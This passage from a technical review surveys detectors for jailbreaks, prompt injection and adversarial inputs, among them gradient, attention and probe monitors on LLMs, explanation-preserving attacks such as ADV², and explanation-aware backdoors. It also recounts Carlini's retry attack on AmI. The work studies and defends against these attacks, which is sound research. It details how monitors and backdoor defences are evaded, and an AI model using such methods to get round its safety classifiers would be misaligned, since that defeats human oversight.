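Attention Tracker performed close to chance on AgentDojo, which simulates applications such as a bank and an office chat. One reason is that attention to the instruction often rose during an attack instead of falling, as it did in 41.7% of heads in the smallest model. Attention Tracker's selection rule discards all such heads, while AttnDA can use them. But AttnDA's score of 0.94 is based on only 51 AgentDojo samples, split between training and testing, and it scored at most 0.65 when trained on any of the other collections.

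Hung and colleagues call the overhead negligible, since the model computes attention anyway. Kawasaki and Lee found that the added time was only a few milliseconds, but storing the full attention maps raised peak memory from 1.7 to 9.6 GB for an input of 2,048 tokens. The maps grow with the square of the input length, which is a problem for agents that read long documents. Software that kept only the last token's weights could avoid most of this extra memory use.

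### Gradients on parameters and on tokens

*GradSafe* (Xie, Fang and colleagues, 2024) attaches the reply "Sure" to each prompt and computes the gradient of the model's loss with respect to its parameters. This gradient describes how the parameters would have to change to make the model more likely to comply. Xie and colleagues argue that for harmful requests these changes must undo the model's safety training, so the gradients are similar across such requests.

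One gradient-based detector splits the parameters of Llama-2 7B into about 2.5 million slices, each a row or column. For each slice, it averages the gradients from two harmful prompts, then measures the cosine similarity between that average and the gradient of each harmful prompt and each of two safe ones. It keeps the roughly 200,000 slices where harmful prompts score more than 1 higher than safe ones. It scores a new prompt by its average similarity over these slices and flags the prompt if the score is above 0.25.

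XSTest, a collection designed to expose needless refusals, has 200 unsafe prompts and 250 safe ones. The precision and recall in the paper imply these counts:

| Detector | Unsafe prompts caught (of 200) | False alarms (of 250) |
|---|---|---|
| GradSafe | 190 | 32 |
| Llama Guard (Llama-2 trained as a safety filter) | 165 | 38 |
| GPT-4, asked whether the prompt is safe | 194 | 27 |
| Llama-2, asked the same | 198 | 191 |

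GradSafe had a detection rate of 95% and a false positive rate of 12.8%. Its gradients come from the same Llama-2 model that raised 191 false alarms when asked directly, so they contain information that the model's answers do not. On ToxicChat, a collection of real user prompts, GradSafe detected 66.7% of the toxic prompts, and about a quarter of its alarms were false.

Xie and colleagues use "unsafe" and "jailbreak" interchangeably, but a blunt request for something harmful is not a jailbreak, because an ordinary model would refuse it. The XSTest result is therefore weak evidence of how well the method detects prompts that get past refusals. The method also needs a model with safety training. On the version of Llama-2 without it, the area under the precision-recall curve (which plots the share of alarms that are real against the detection rate) fell from 0.936 to 0.574, where guessing would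 give 0.44. Each check takes a forward and a backward pass through the model, while ordinary use needs only the forward pass.

Hu, Chen and Ho (2024), in *Token Highlighter*, use gradients to find the part of a prompt that does the damage. They take the sentence y = "Sure, I'd like to help you with this." and compute, for each token's embedding xᵢ (the list of numbers that represents it in the model),

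influence(xᵢ) = ‖∇ log P(y | x)‖₂

where the gradient is taken with respect to xᵢ alone. The method then shrinks the embeddings of the most influential quarter of the tokens, to 0.3 or 0.5 of their size depending on the model, and lets the model answer the weakened prompt.

On Vicuna 7B, Token Highlighter cut the average success rate of six jailbreak methods from 73.0% to 14.2%. Llama-2 resisted most of these attacks under every defence tested. Token Highlighter has no detection or false positive rate because it never flags prompts. It also weakens a quarter of the tokens in harmless prompts, which can make the model's answers worse. When combined with a system prompt reminding Vicuna to behave responsibly, shrinking these tokens to 0.5 of their original size gave a 36.2% attack success rate, and a judge preferred the model's answers to a reference model's 65.3% of the time. Shrinking them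 to 0.3 lowered the attack success rate to 2.3%, but also lowered the preference rate to 53.6%. The method needs one extra forward and backward pass per prompt.

In harmless prompts, the most influential tokens were usually words like "How" and "Please", or punctuation. A detector might be able to use this difference, but Hu and colleagues did not build one. *Tracing Target Answers in Poisoned Retrieval Corpora via Token Influence Attribution* (2026) uses the same influence score to locate answers that an attacker has planted in documents a model retrieves.

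### Small classifiers on internal features

A probe is a small classifier that reads the model's hidden state h, the list of activations at some layer and token. The simplest kind computes

p = 1 / (1 + exp(−(w·h + b)))

where training sets the weights w and the constant b. The model has already computed h, so the probe costs almost nothing. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, estimate that a probe on every layer of a 27-billion-parameter model needs about 377,000 operations per token, while a separate 4-billion-parameter classifier needs about 8 billion.

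A probe built at Anthropic reads the model's answer along with the prompt. In a month-long trial on real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5, it sent about 5.5% of exchanges to a larger classifier, and the two together flagged 0.05% of all exchanges for refusal. The system used 3.5% as much computation as Anthropic's previous classifiers.

Kramár, Engels and colleagues used probes to screen prompts to Gemini 2.5 Flash for requests to help with cyberattacks (*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, 2026). Their best probe made fewer errors than some prompted language models and cost less than a ten-thousandth as much to run. Google has since deployed probes of this kind. Simple probes that average scores over all tokens worked poorly on long inputs. If 50 harmful tokens score +5 each and all others score −1, the average is +2 in a prompt of 100 tokens but −0.97 in one of 10,000, so the longer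 prompt looks harmless. The team's best design instead takes the highest weighted average over any ten consecutive tokens.

Kale and Vishwanath (2026) ran the most informative test of prompt-injection detection on recent models, in *Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection*. They trained probes on six open models, including Qwen3.5-9B, gpt-oss-20b and Gemma-4-31B, working as agents in AgentDojo. The usual test compares moments when the agent has just read injected text with other moments in the same runs. Kale and Vishwanath showed that a classifier could reach an AUC of 0.91 to 0.98 on this test using only seven numbers, such as the step count and the length of the latest tool output, without access to the model or the text.

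They then built harder comparisons. A clean twin is the same moment of the same task without the injection, and a look-alike contains a harmless notice formatted like the attack. They also inserted harmless instructions addressed to people, such as a request to bring a laptop to a workshop. Finally, they trained new probes with clean twins and look-alikes among the harmless examples. The table gives the median percentage flagged at a threshold of 0.5. "Known" applications appeared in the probe's training data.

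| Input | Standard probe, known | New probe, known | Standard probe, new | New probe, new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean twins | 80 | 17 | 70 | 6 |
| Harmless look-alikes | 98 | 11 | 94 | 10 |
| Harmless instructions | 90 | 33 | 82 | 15 |
| Attacks without special formatting | 98 | 96 | 95 | 58 |

The standard probe had mostly learned where in a conversation injections occur and how they are formatted. In known applications, if 1% of tool outputs carried attacks, the standard probe would send 315,000 of every million outputs to a second check, while the new probe would send 74,000. In new applications, the new probe gave few false alarms but missed many more of the plainly worded attacks.

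Kale and Vishwanath also compared the probe with a simple classifier that sees only the raw input, a test that most of the network-traffic studies left out. A word-frequency filter trained on the same improved data told attacks from their clean twins about as well as the probe or better. In new applications, with thresholds carried over from training, the filter stopped 38% of the attacks that had fooled the agent, and the probe stopped 82%. But when they reset each threshold to flag 1% of the new application's normal tool outputs, the filter stopped 87% and the probe 74%. An operator who has a sample of normal tool outputs may therefore detect few additional attacks by reading the model's internals, though the probe was better at catching plainly worded attacks.

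### Which of these signals are explanations

Token Highlighter's influence scores are feature attributions if we treat the tokens as the features and the model's tendency to answer as the decision. Like other gradient maps, however, they measure how sensitive the decision is to each token more than how much each token contributes to it.

The other signals are internal measurements. Attention gives each token a weight, but the weights show only how one head mixes information, and later layers can amplify or cancel that head's output. GradSafe uses gradients with respect to the model's parameters, which don't assign a score to any token. A probe uses the model's internal state but doesn't show which words produced it. These detectors are more like the activation monitors that Vashagh and Razavi-Far attacked than like detectors built on SHAP values, so their detection rates are weak evidence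 that attacks produce abnormal explanations.

### Reading scores from fixed prompt collections

A detector that scores well on one collection of prompts often does not score well on another. Kawasaki and Lee trained a logistic regression on hidden states, and its AUC was 0.87 to 0.99 when training and test prompts came from the same collection but averaged 0.58 when they came from different ones. *When Benchmarks Lie* (2026) therefore tests a similar classifier on collections left out of its training. With Llama-3.1-8B, the classifier caught 68.2% of indirect injections at a false positive rate of 3.5%, while a language model asked to judge the same prompts caught 46.0%. If 1% of inputs carried an injection, about one in six of the classifier's alarms would be real.

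Real attackers can also try again, so a detection rate measured on one attempt per prompt doesn't show how their chance of success grows with repeated attempts. According to Anthropic figures reported by VentureBeat, an injection against Claude Opus 4.6 on a system with a graphical interface succeeded 17.8% of the time on the first attempt without safeguards. By the 200th attempt, the success rate had reached 78.6% without safeguards and 57.1% with them. Attacks on later models succeed less often. According to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*, 2.0% of attacks on Claude Opus 5 succeeded within 15 attempts in a test by the security firm Gray Swan, down from 5.5% for Opus 4.8.

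Attackers who know about such monitors have weakened them, and Kramár and colleagues report that their techniques do not significantly reduce the success of adaptive attacks. A fixed collection of prompts cannot measure how well a new detector resists adaptive attacks, because the prompts were written without knowledge of that detector. Scores on a fixed collection are still useful for rejecting detectors that fail even on old attacks, and for comparing the rest at the same false positive rate.

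As well as running fixed tests, Cunningham and colleagues paid people to attack the live system. In about 1,700 hours and 198,000 attempts, the attackers found one serious weakness in the version with the probe, but no single jailbreak that worked on all eight target questions. Paid attackers had also found no such jailbreak in an earlier version without the probe, but experts outside the programme later found some, using substantial effort and automated tools.

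## Attacks that change the prediction and keep the explanation normal

An explanation-based detector treats a normal explanation as a sign that nobody has altered the input. An attacker who knows this can look for an input that the classifier gets wrong but whose explanation still looks normal. Attacks that control the explanation are called explanation-aware, and Noppel and Wressnegger sort them by which outputs the attacker changes. An explanation-preserving attack changes the prediction and keeps the explanation. A dual attack changes both, for example to show an explanation the attacker has chosen. A prediction-preserving attack changes only the explanation, so it can mislead an analyst but doesn't cause a misclassification.

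Explanation-preserving attacks are possible partly because an explanation often contains far fewer numbers than the input. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Adversarial Environments* (Noppel, 2026) uses Grad-CAM to explain how a ResNet20 network classifies CIFAR-10 photographs. Each photograph has 3,072 numbers, and its heatmap has 64 before Grad-CAM enlarges it. Keeping the heatmap fixed under a very small change to the photograph imposes 64 conditions, which leaves at least 3,008 independent directions for pushing the photograph towards another class. SHAP leaves less freedom, because a flow with 39 features has 39 SHAP values. But ordinary explanations vary, so the detector has to accept a range of values, and the attacker only needs to keep the explanation within that range. The port scanner that padded its packets a little less did this, because the smaller padding kept both attributions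 positive.

A normal explanation is therefore less reassuring to an operator when attackers can imitate one. Suppose 1% of inputs are adversarial and a detector wrongly flags 1% of ordinary inputs. If it catches 90% of attacks, about 0.1% of the inputs it passes are adversarial. If attackers learn to imitate normal explanations and the detection rate falls to 5%, that share rises to 0.96%, close to the 1% expected without a detector.

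### Matching a chosen explanation

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2018), in *Interpretable Deep Learning under Fire*, built an attack of this kind called ADV². The attacker starts with an ordinary input x₀ and picks a wrong class t and an attribution map m. The attack then looks for an input x that minimises

−log p(t | x) + λ · ‖g(x) − m‖², subject to ‖x − x₀‖∞ ≤ ε

where p(t | x) is the probability that the classifier gives to the wrong class, and g(x) is the attribution map for x. The first term falls as the classifier becomes more confident in the wrong class. The second falls as the map gets closer to the chosen one, and λ sets the balance between them. As in PGD, no pixel may move by more than ε. The attacker is white-box and also knows the explanation method.

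Zhang and colleagues tested ADV² on four explanation methods: the plain gradient map, CAM, MASK and RTS. CAM, the forerunner of Grad-CAM, combines activations from the network's last convolutional layer. MASK searches for a small part of the image that lowers the class's score when replaced with noise. RTS is a separate neural network trained to predict the map directly. They attacked two large classifiers, ResNet-50 and DenseNet-169, using 1,000 images from ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. In the main test, the chosen map was the one for the unaltered image.

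ADV² reached the chosen wrong class in 96% to 100% of attempts, with an average confidence of at least 0.98. PGD, which doesn't control the explanation, succeeded every time, so controlling it lowered the success rate by at most four percentage points. ADV²'s attribution maps were over 60% closer than PGD's to the maps of the unaltered images. The overlap between the ADV² maps and the originals, measured as the area both highlighted divided by the area either highlighted, averaged above 0.5 for all four explanation methods and above 0.9 for RTS. On a classifier for skin diseases, it was above 0.62.

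Maps that score just above 0.5 still differ visibly. If two maps each highlight 100 pixels and share 70 of them, the score is 70/130, or 0.54, even though 30% of each highlighted area differs. An automatic detector might pick up such differences, but Zhang and colleagues only compared the maps and did not run an explanation-based detector on them. Their results therefore don't show how often an attack would both change the prediction and evade a detector.

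Copying the original image's map may also fail against some detectors. If a 4 is misread as a 9, for example, Ko and Lim's detector would compare its map with those of real 9s. ADV² lets attackers choose any map, so against this detector they would copy one from a real 9.

Zhang and colleagues tested ADV² against another kind of detector, feature squeezing, which simplifies an image by blurring it or reducing its colour levels and checks whether the prediction changes. Depending on the simplification, feature squeezing caught 75% to 99% of ADV² images aimed at MASK or RTS. After the researchers adapted the attack to evade it, feature squeezing caught only 3% to 52%, and the attribution maps stayed about as close to the originals as they had with the unadapted attack. They report each simplification separately, so it is unclear whether one image could evade all of them at once.

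Noppel found ADV² less effective on CIFAR-10 with ε = 8/255. When it had to move every image into one fixed class and keep the explanation, it succeeded on 31% of images with Grad-CAM and 49% with gradient maps. These figures include the 10% of images that already belonged to that class. When the target could be each image's most likely wrong class, a similar attack fooled the classifier every time and barely changed the Grad-CAM explanations. An intrusion detector that only labels flows harmless or hostile has one wrong class per flow, so it is unclear which result it would resemble.

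Zhang and colleagues suggest that an attacker without access to the model could train a substitute classifier and attack that, but they didn't test this. Noppel tried ADV² images made for one network on two others with the same design. With Grad-CAM, only 15% were classified as the attacker's chosen class, and the forged explanations no longer matched their targets. Keeping the classifier secret may therefore help more against ADV² than against ordinary attacks, which often transfer between models.

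### The gap between prediction and explanation

Zhang and colleagues propose that it is easy to change the prediction while keeping the explanation because each explanation method describes only part of what the classifier does. Gradient maps show local sensitivity, for example, while MASK compares inputs with outputs and ignores the layers between. The attacker has to make the classifier look normal only in the respect that the method measures. An explanation that fully described why the classifier made its decision ought to make this difficult. Zhang and colleagues call the part that the method leaves out the prediction-interpretation gap.

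Two experiments tested whether ADV² could control the prediction and the explanation independently. The first used a random rectangle or circle, unrelated to the image, as the target map. The attack still made the classifier predict the wrong class in 99% to 100% of attempts. With CAM, the forged map differed from the requested shape by an average of 0.04 on a scale from 0 to 1, and from the original map by 0.50. Gradient maps were harder to control, and the same two differences were 0.10 and 0.16. In the second experiment, the attacker made the classifier predict one class and copied the map from an image of a different class, again with success rates near 100%.

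These results fit the proposed cause but don't prove it, because even a complete explanation could be easy to forge if the classifier processed adversarial inputs much like ordinary ones. Vashagh and Razavi-Far's attacks on activation monitors suggest that attackers can also make a network's internal activity look normal.

Some explanation methods do tie the explanation to the prediction. The attributions from SHAP and Integrated Gradients add up to the score minus a base value. If an attack moves a class score from f(x₀) to f(x), its attributions must therefore satisfy

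Σ |φᵢ(x) − φᵢ(x₀)| ≥ |f(x) − f(x₀)|

provided the base value stays the same. Zhang and colleagues prove a similar bound for Integrated Gradients. An attack that lowers a score from 0.9 to 0.3 must therefore move the attributions by at least 0.6 in total. For a flow with 39 features, this is an average of at least 0.015 per feature. For an ImageNet photograph of 224 × 224 pixels with three colour values each, it is only 0.000004 per value, which would be very hard to notice.

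The bound is therefore stronger for network flows. But it compares the altered input with the original, which the detector doesn't have. An attacker can also satisfy it with attributions like those of ordinary harmless flows.

### Models tampered with before deployment

Forging an explanation separately for every input takes time. In one of Noppel's measurements, forging Grad-CAM explanations for ten images took about 90 seconds on a consumer graphics card. An attacker who can tamper with the classifier before its owner installs it can do most of this work in advance by training a backdoor into the model. The model then behaves normally until an input contains a trigger, such as a small square in one corner. The owner might have downloaded the model or paid a dishonest company to train it.

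Explanations often reveal an ordinary backdoor by highlighting the trigger as the reason for the prediction. Noppel trained explanation-aware backdoors to prevent this. Training pushed the model to assign the attacker's class to images with the trigger, but to keep the explanation that an untampered model would give for the same images without it. On CIFAR-10 with Grad-CAM, the tampered model classified 91.3% of ordinary images correctly, compared with 91.9% before tampering. It assigned the attacker's class to 99.9% of images with the trigger.

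Noppel then attacked two defences that rely on Grad-CAM. SentiNet cuts out the part of an input that the explanation highlights and pastes it onto clean images. If the pasted part changes the predictions for most of these images, it is probably a trigger. Februus paints over the highlighted part with plausible content before the classifier processes the image.

| Test | Ordinary backdoor | Explanation-aware backdoor |
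|---|---|---|
| Overlap between SentiNet's cut-out and the trigger | 0.71 | 0.00 |
| Accuracy in separating triggered from clean images with SentiNet | 99% | 61% |
| Attack success after Februus | 6.3% | 99.9% |

Guessing would give 50% in the second row. Both defences failed because they never examined the part of the image with the trigger. They look for a trigger's location, so the result doesn't show whether an autoencoder trained on explanations for each class would detect the backdoor. Such a detector might flag a dog labelled as a car, because the heatmap would still suit a dog.

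The second case study concerns Android malware. Noppel used 129,728 apps, about a tenth of them malicious, and trained a neural network on features from the Drebin system, such as permissions and web addresses. The training apps dated from 2014 and the test apps from 2015 and 2016. The trigger was a set of rare web addresses, which an attacker can add to an app without affecting how it runs. In this dual attack, the explanation for any app with the trigger was meant to show the ten features most common in harmless apps.

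Over ten repetitions, the tampered models labelled every malicious test app with the trigger as harmless, and 99.9% of the top ten features matched the attacker's list. Apps without the trigger kept 88% of their original top ten features. The F1 score on these apps barely changed, from 0.679 to 0.672, but the mix of errors did. The share of alarms that were correct fell from 66% to 57%, while the detection rate for malware rose from 70% to 81%. An owner with a trusted model for comparison might notice this shift.

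The attack would probably mislead an analyst who reads the explanations one at a time, since each lists features that harmless apps often have. But nearly every app with the trigger gets the same list, so a detector that compares explanations across apps could look for the repetition. Noppel did not test such a detector. An attacker could respond by using several triggers and explanations, as Noppel did with four on images.

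SHAP and LIME are vulnerable to tampering as well. They explain a classifier's scores, whereas an owner usually checks only its decisions. Two models can both classify an app as malicious, one with a score of 0.51 and the other with 0.99, and get different explanations. Noppel describes attacks that reshape the scores on either side of the decision boundary without moving the boundary much. In one, the explanation of an input with a trigger highlighted the opposite corner of the image. The attacks also worked on tabular data, and an attacker could carry them out by adding poisoned examples to the training data, without direct access to the model.

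In another attack, the attacker plants an ordinary backdoor by poisoning the training data, then slightly alters the rest of each image to hide the trigger from the explanation. After Noppel added poisoned copies equal to 1% of the training images, the trigger and alteration together always produced the chosen class. The mean squared difference between the resulting Grad-CAM explanation and that of an untampered model was 0.001, compared with 0.124 for the trigger alone. When Noppel tested the images on another poisoned model, the trigger still worked, but the alteration no longer hid it from the explanation (the difference was 0.107).

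Noppel also found that explanations were harder to forge in parts of an image that the attacker couldn't change. With one quarter of the image left unchanged, the forgery error for gradient maps was 0.199 in that quarter and about 0.13 in the others. Something similar may hold for network flows, where the attacker can't freely change every feature. If so, a detector might do better by giving more weight to the attributions of the features that are hardest to change, but this needs to be tested on real traffic.

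### What a robust explanation would have to guarantee

Noppel and Wressnegger found that researchers use the word "robust" for several different properties of explanations. They describe each property by a limit on how much explanations may differ and the pairs of inputs to which that limit applies. The table gives an example of each property, using the port scan whose attributions were 0.5 and 0.3 before the attacker padded its packets.

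| Notion | What it requires | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Similarity | Two explanations differ by no more than a fixed amount | With a limit of 0.05, (0.48, 0.31) is close enough and (0.35, −0.15) is not |
| Lipschitz continuity | The difference between explanations is at most K times the difference between inputs | With K = 2, inputs 0.01 apart have explanations at most 0.02 apart |
| Equality | The explanations are identical | A gradient map is constant wherever the model is linear |
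| Restriction to nearby inputs | The limit applies only within a chosen distance | A scan need not have the same explanation as a video call |
| Restriction to one class | The limit applies only if both inputs get the same prediction | The limit covers two flows labelled hostile, but not a hostile flow and a harmless one |

The formal definitions ignore differences in overall scale. Some notions imply others. For instance, if an explanation is Lipschitz continuous with K = 2, any two inputs within 0.1 of each other have explanations within 0.2 of each other. A guarantee may also hold only around a particular input. Randomised smoothing, which runs the model on many noisy copies of an input, can guarantee with high probability that a certain number of top features stay the same within a fixed distance of that input.

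All these notions treat stability as desirable, which is a problem for detection. Noppel and Wressnegger point out that stable explanations help an explanation-preserving attacker, who wants to change the prediction but not the explanation. If a defender guarantees that nearby inputs have similar explanations whatever their class, the attacker doesn't have to work to preserve the explanation. The class restriction removes this guarantee across the decision boundary, but it doesn't require the explanation to change there.

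A defender could add the opposite requirement, that explanations differ by a minimum amount when predictions differ. Noppel and Wressnegger note that this would help a dual attacker who wants to distort the explanation as much as possible. It also wouldn't be enough for a detector, because an explanation can change a lot and still look normal for the new predicted class.

### Using several explanation methods

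If each explanation method shows only part of what the classifier does, checking several at once should make the attack harder. Zhang and colleagues propose this defence because ADV² images aimed at one method rarely fool another. The table shows the average difference between the attribution maps of altered and unaltered images on ResNet-50. Lower numbers are better for the attacker.

| Map compared | Classifier-only attack (PGD) | Attack on gradient map | Attack on CAM | Attack on MASK | Attack on RTS |
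|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient map | 0.10 | 0.04 | 0.09 | 0.12 | 0.10 |
| CAM | 0.22 | 0.24 | 0.05 | 0.34 | 0.17 |
| MASK | 0.28 | 0.22 | 0.18 | 0.09 | 0.20 |
| RTS | 0.22 | 0.24 | 0.13 | 0.74 | 0.01 |

Most attacks on one explanation method left the other methods' maps about as far from normal as PGD did. An attack on MASK made the RTS map much more abnormal. But attacks on CAM also brought the MASK and RTS maps noticeably closer to normal, so the methods are not fully independent.

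Zhang and colleagues did not build the combined detector or test an attack on all four methods at once, and they warn that an attacker could add a term for each method to the objective. Combining methods also raises the false positive rate. If four detectors each wrongly flag 1% of ordinary inputs, their mistakes are independent, and any one of them can raise the alarm, the combined rate is 3.9%.

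Noppel tested an informed attacker against several explanation methods, though with backdoors instead of ADV². A backdoor trained to fool gradient maps had an average error of 0.12 on them but 1.52 on Grad-CAM, so checking Grad-CAM would have exposed it. A backdoor trained to fool gradient maps, Grad-CAM and the related Relevance-CAM together had an error of 0.05 or less on all three. Even without this joint training, Grad-CAM and Relevance-CAM shared some weaknesses, so an ensemble should use methods that work in different ways.

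The attacker still has to know which explanation methods to fool. Noppel argues that preparing for every possible method is probably impractical, which gives a defender some reason to choose methods at random or keep them secret. This protection lasts only while the choice stays secret or the defender's pool includes a method the attacker hasn't prepared for.

Adding noise to the input was less promising, because it reduced the classifier's accuracy on ordinary images long before it stopped the backdoor. SmoothGrad, which averages gradient maps over noisy copies of an input (50 in this test), slightly weakened a backdoor trained on plain gradient maps. When Noppel trained the backdoor against SmoothGrad, the backdoor worked as well as before.

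### Training the explanation method on forged cases

Zhang and colleagues also tried to make the explanation change when the classifier is fooled. RTS is a neural network, so they could retrain it without changing the classifier. During training, they ran ADV² and rewarded RTS for giving each altered image a different map from the original image's. They call this adversarial interpretation distillation.

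ADV² could no longer produce maps that closely resembled those of unaltered images when it attacked the retrained RTS, while the maps for unaltered images stayed almost the same. The retrained version also reacted more strongly to random noise when the noise made the classifier give a wrong answer. Zhang and colleagues appear to have aimed ADV² at the retrained version, which would make this a test against an informed attacker. However, they used the same type of attack in training and testing, and they don't report a detection rate or a false positive rate.

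This response does the opposite of most work on robust explanations by deliberately making the explanation change with the prediction, which is closer to what a detector needs. But it works only for explanation methods with trainable parameters. Gradient maps, SHAP and LIME calculate their attributions from the classifier, so changing how they react would mean changing the classifier or the calculation.

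### Explanation-aware adversarial training

Ordinary adversarial training teaches the classifier the correct labels for altered inputs. Explanation-aware adversarial training uses attacks that also control the explanation, and adds a penalty if the explanation differs from the original model's explanation of the unaltered input. Without this comparison with the original model, a classifier could get a perfect stability score by giving every image the same useless explanation.

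Noppel extended three established training methods in this way: PGD training, TRADES and MART. TRADES separates the error on ordinary images from the change an attack causes, and MART gives more weight to images that are difficult for the model. The comparison also included two defences, ATEX and CRC, which stabilise explanations without training on real attacks. All tests used Grad-CAM and CIFAR-10.

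The table shows results against an explanation-preserving attack. Explanation shift is the mean squared difference between the explanations of the altered and unaltered images. Time is how long one pass through the training data takes.

| Training | Accuracy, unaltered | Accuracy under attack | Explanation shift | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 91.9% | 0.0% | 0.000 | – |
| PGD, ordinary | 76.1% | 35.0% | 0.017 | 91 s |
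| PGD, explanation-aware | 75.0% | 36.7% | 0.012 | 607 s |
| TRADES, ordinary | 79.8% | 31.2% | 0.016 | 96 s |
| TRADES, explanation-aware | 80.3% | 31.8% | 0.009 | 589 s |
| MART, ordinary | 74.6% | 38.0% | 0.017 | 95 s |
| MART, explanation-aware | 71.6% | 38.2% | 0.019 | 606 s |
| ATEX | 87.8% | 2.6% | 0.008 | 757 s |
| CRC | 77.2% | 1.3% | 0.030 | 120 s |

Noppel tested these defences against an informed attacker, retuning the attack for every trained model and giving it 500 steps, compared with the 200 used in explanation-aware training. Adversarial training still kept 31% to 38% of predictions correct. The explanation-aware versions gained at most 1.7 percentage points over ordinary adversarial training and took about six times as long.

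Ordinary PGD training was sometimes clearly better than explanation-aware PGD training. A prediction-preserving attack that tried to make the explanation show a square succeeded on 99.9% of images after explanation-aware training, but on only 0.3% after ordinary training. In a dual attack with the same square, the success rate for the explanation was at most 0.5% after either kind of training. Noppel concludes that the extra effort of explanation-aware training currently brings little or no benefit, and leaves open why ordinary training protects explanations so well.

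The gain in classification doesn't make the remaining attacks easier to detect. After ordinary PGD training, the attack still cut accuracy from 76.1% to 35.0%, fooling the model on more than half of the images it otherwise classified correctly, yet the explanations of the attacked images barely changed.

Adversarial training may even make ordinary attacks harder to detect. When the attacker ignored the explanation, the average shift was 0.061 on the undefended model and 0.035 after ordinary PGD training. The smaller shift would give a detector a weaker signal, unless the explanations of unaltered images also became less varied, which Noppel did not measure. Anyone who combines adversarial training with an explanation-based detector should retrain the detector on the new model and measure attack success against the combined system.

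## A detector claimed, broken and defended: Attacks Meet Interpretability

An attacker can beat some detectors without forging an explanation, by making ordinary adversarial inputs until one goes undetected. In 2019 Nicholas Carlini beat Attacks Meet Interpretability (AmI) this way. AmI is a detector for face recognition, and its designers had reported that it caught 94% of adversarial images. In 2023 another team replied that AmI could still catch Carlini's images with one setting changed. The three papers reached conflicting conclusions largely because they measured different things.

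### How AmI works

In *Attacks Meet Interpretability*, Tao, Ma and colleagues (2018) argued that a network recognises an ordinary face by features that people use too, such as the eyes, nose and mouth. An adversarial image leaves these features almost unchanged, but the network misidentifies the person, so the network must be relying on something else. Their detector, AmI, makes a second version of the network that relies more on the human-recognisable features, and flags an image if the two versions identify different people. It does this without computing feature attributions.

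The researchers first find the neurons tied to each facial feature. For the nose, they paste other people's noses onto a photograph and note which neurons change by more than the median for their layer. They then paste the original nose onto other people's faces and note which neurons change by no more than the median. A neuron that meets both conditions is a "witness" for the nose. The researchers used ten photographs to find witnesses for the nose, the mouth and each eye in VGG-Face, a widely used face-recognition network.

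Each test keeps about half of a layer, so if the tests were unrelated, about 128 neurons in a layer of 512 would pass both. But no feature had more than 19 witnesses in any layer. Neurons that react strongly to a new nose evidently also tend to react strongly to a new face around the old nose, and few respond to the nose alone.

The second step changes the activations, layer by layer, each time the second network processes an image. A witness with activation v gets the new value

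v′ = 1.15v + (1 − exp(−(v − min) / (βσ))) · v

where min is the smallest value, σ is the standard deviation of the witnesses' values in that layer, and β is 60. Other neurons shrink if they are above the witnesses' mean μ:

v′ = exp(−(v − μ) / (100σ)) · v

In some layers, AmI also trims the edges off the other neurons' activation maps and stretches what remains back to full size, for example from 28 × 28 to 24 × 24 and back.

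The later dispute was about the value of β. A smaller β strengthens the witnesses more. If a witness is three standard deviations above the minimum, its activation is multiplied by 1.20 when β = 60 and by 1.60 when β = 5.

### What the original tests found

Tao and colleagues tested seven attacks. Two add a visible patch to the face, one of them shaped like a pair of glasses. Three are versions of the Carlini and Wagner attack, which limit the change to the image under the L0, L2 or L∞ norm. The last two are FGSM and BIM. The researchers ran the first five attacks with two choices of target person, which made twelve settings in total, each with 100 adversarial images. AmI's detection rate ranged from 85% to 100%. Its false positive rate was 9.9%, and 9.0% on 1,000 photographs from a different collection.

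They also tested partial versions of AmI and compared it with feature squeezing, the detector that simplifies images. The detection rates below are averages over the twelve settings.

| Version | Detection rate | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| Full AmI | 94% | 9.9% |
| Weakening and trimming only | 89% | 7.9% |
| Strengthening only | 58% | 2.3% |
| Witnesses need only pass the first test | 95% | 20.4% |
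| Witnesses need only pass the second test | 90% | 30.6% |
| Full AmI without the nose witnesses | 93% | 27.4% |
| Feature squeezing | 55% | 23.3% |

Leaving out one feature barely lowered AmI's detection rate, so Tao and colleagues call it robust to the choice of witnesses. But leaving out the nose nearly tripled the false positive rate. The witnesses seem to matter mainly for keeping the two networks in agreement on ordinary faces.

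It is less clear whether the witnesses also explain the detections. Most of the detection rate comes from weakening and trimming the other neurons, and the paper has no control that replaces the witnesses with randomly chosen neurons. Strengthening alone caught 97% to 100% of the L2 images but only 8% to 19% of those with patches or glasses. Because the L2 attack minimises the change to an image, its images often end up just past the decision boundary, where almost any alteration to the network could change the label again. AmI may therefore have been detecting decisions that were easy to change, regardless of which features they depended on.

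NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, accepted *Attacks Meet Interpretability* (2018) as a spotlight, a distinction for about the top 3% of submissions. One reviewer asked why strengthening alone failed against patches and glasses. The reviewers also asked whether the idea would work beyond faces and objected to loose talk of causality. None of the three asked what the attacker was assumed to know, or requested a test against an attacker who knew about AmI. Yet the paper cites *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* (2017), in which Carlini and Wagner defeated ten earlier detectors with attacks designed for them.

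### Carlini's attack

The entire abstract of *Is AmI (Attacks Meet Interpretability) Robust to Adversarial Examples?* (Carlini, 2019) is "No." Carlini's first complaint is that the AmI paper states no threat model, so readers can't tell which attacks the defence is meant to stop. AmI's designers told him they had meant an L∞ limit of 0.01, which lets each pixel's brightness change by about two and a half of its 255 steps. Carlini points out that most earlier work allowed about three times as much (8/255). The limit also doesn't cover every attack in the original tests, since patches, glasses and the L0 attack can change individual pixels far more.

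Carlini kept to this limit. He picked a wrong person at random and made an image that the original network confidently labelled as that person, ignoring the second network. He then checked whether the second network gave the same wrong name. If it didn't, AmI would have flagged the image, so he tried again with another random target. This always succeeded, after a median of 25 attempts. Carlini therefore puts AmI's detection rate at 0%, below its false positive rate of 9.9%.

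The 0% covers only the images left after Carlini discarded every one that AmI caught. Any detector that sometimes misses would score 0% on this measure. One that missed a single image in 1,000 would have its first miss after a median of 693 attempts. The comparison with the false positive rate is also uneven, because nobody discarded the ordinary images that AmI flagged.

The median of 25 is more informative. If every attempt has the same chance p of escaping, then (1 − p)²⁵ = 0.5, which makes p about 2.7%. By this rough estimate, AmI caught about 97% of individual attempts, slightly more than its designers had claimed. The claimed detection rate and the attack's success can both be right, because a persistent attacker can eventually succeed even when most single attempts fail.

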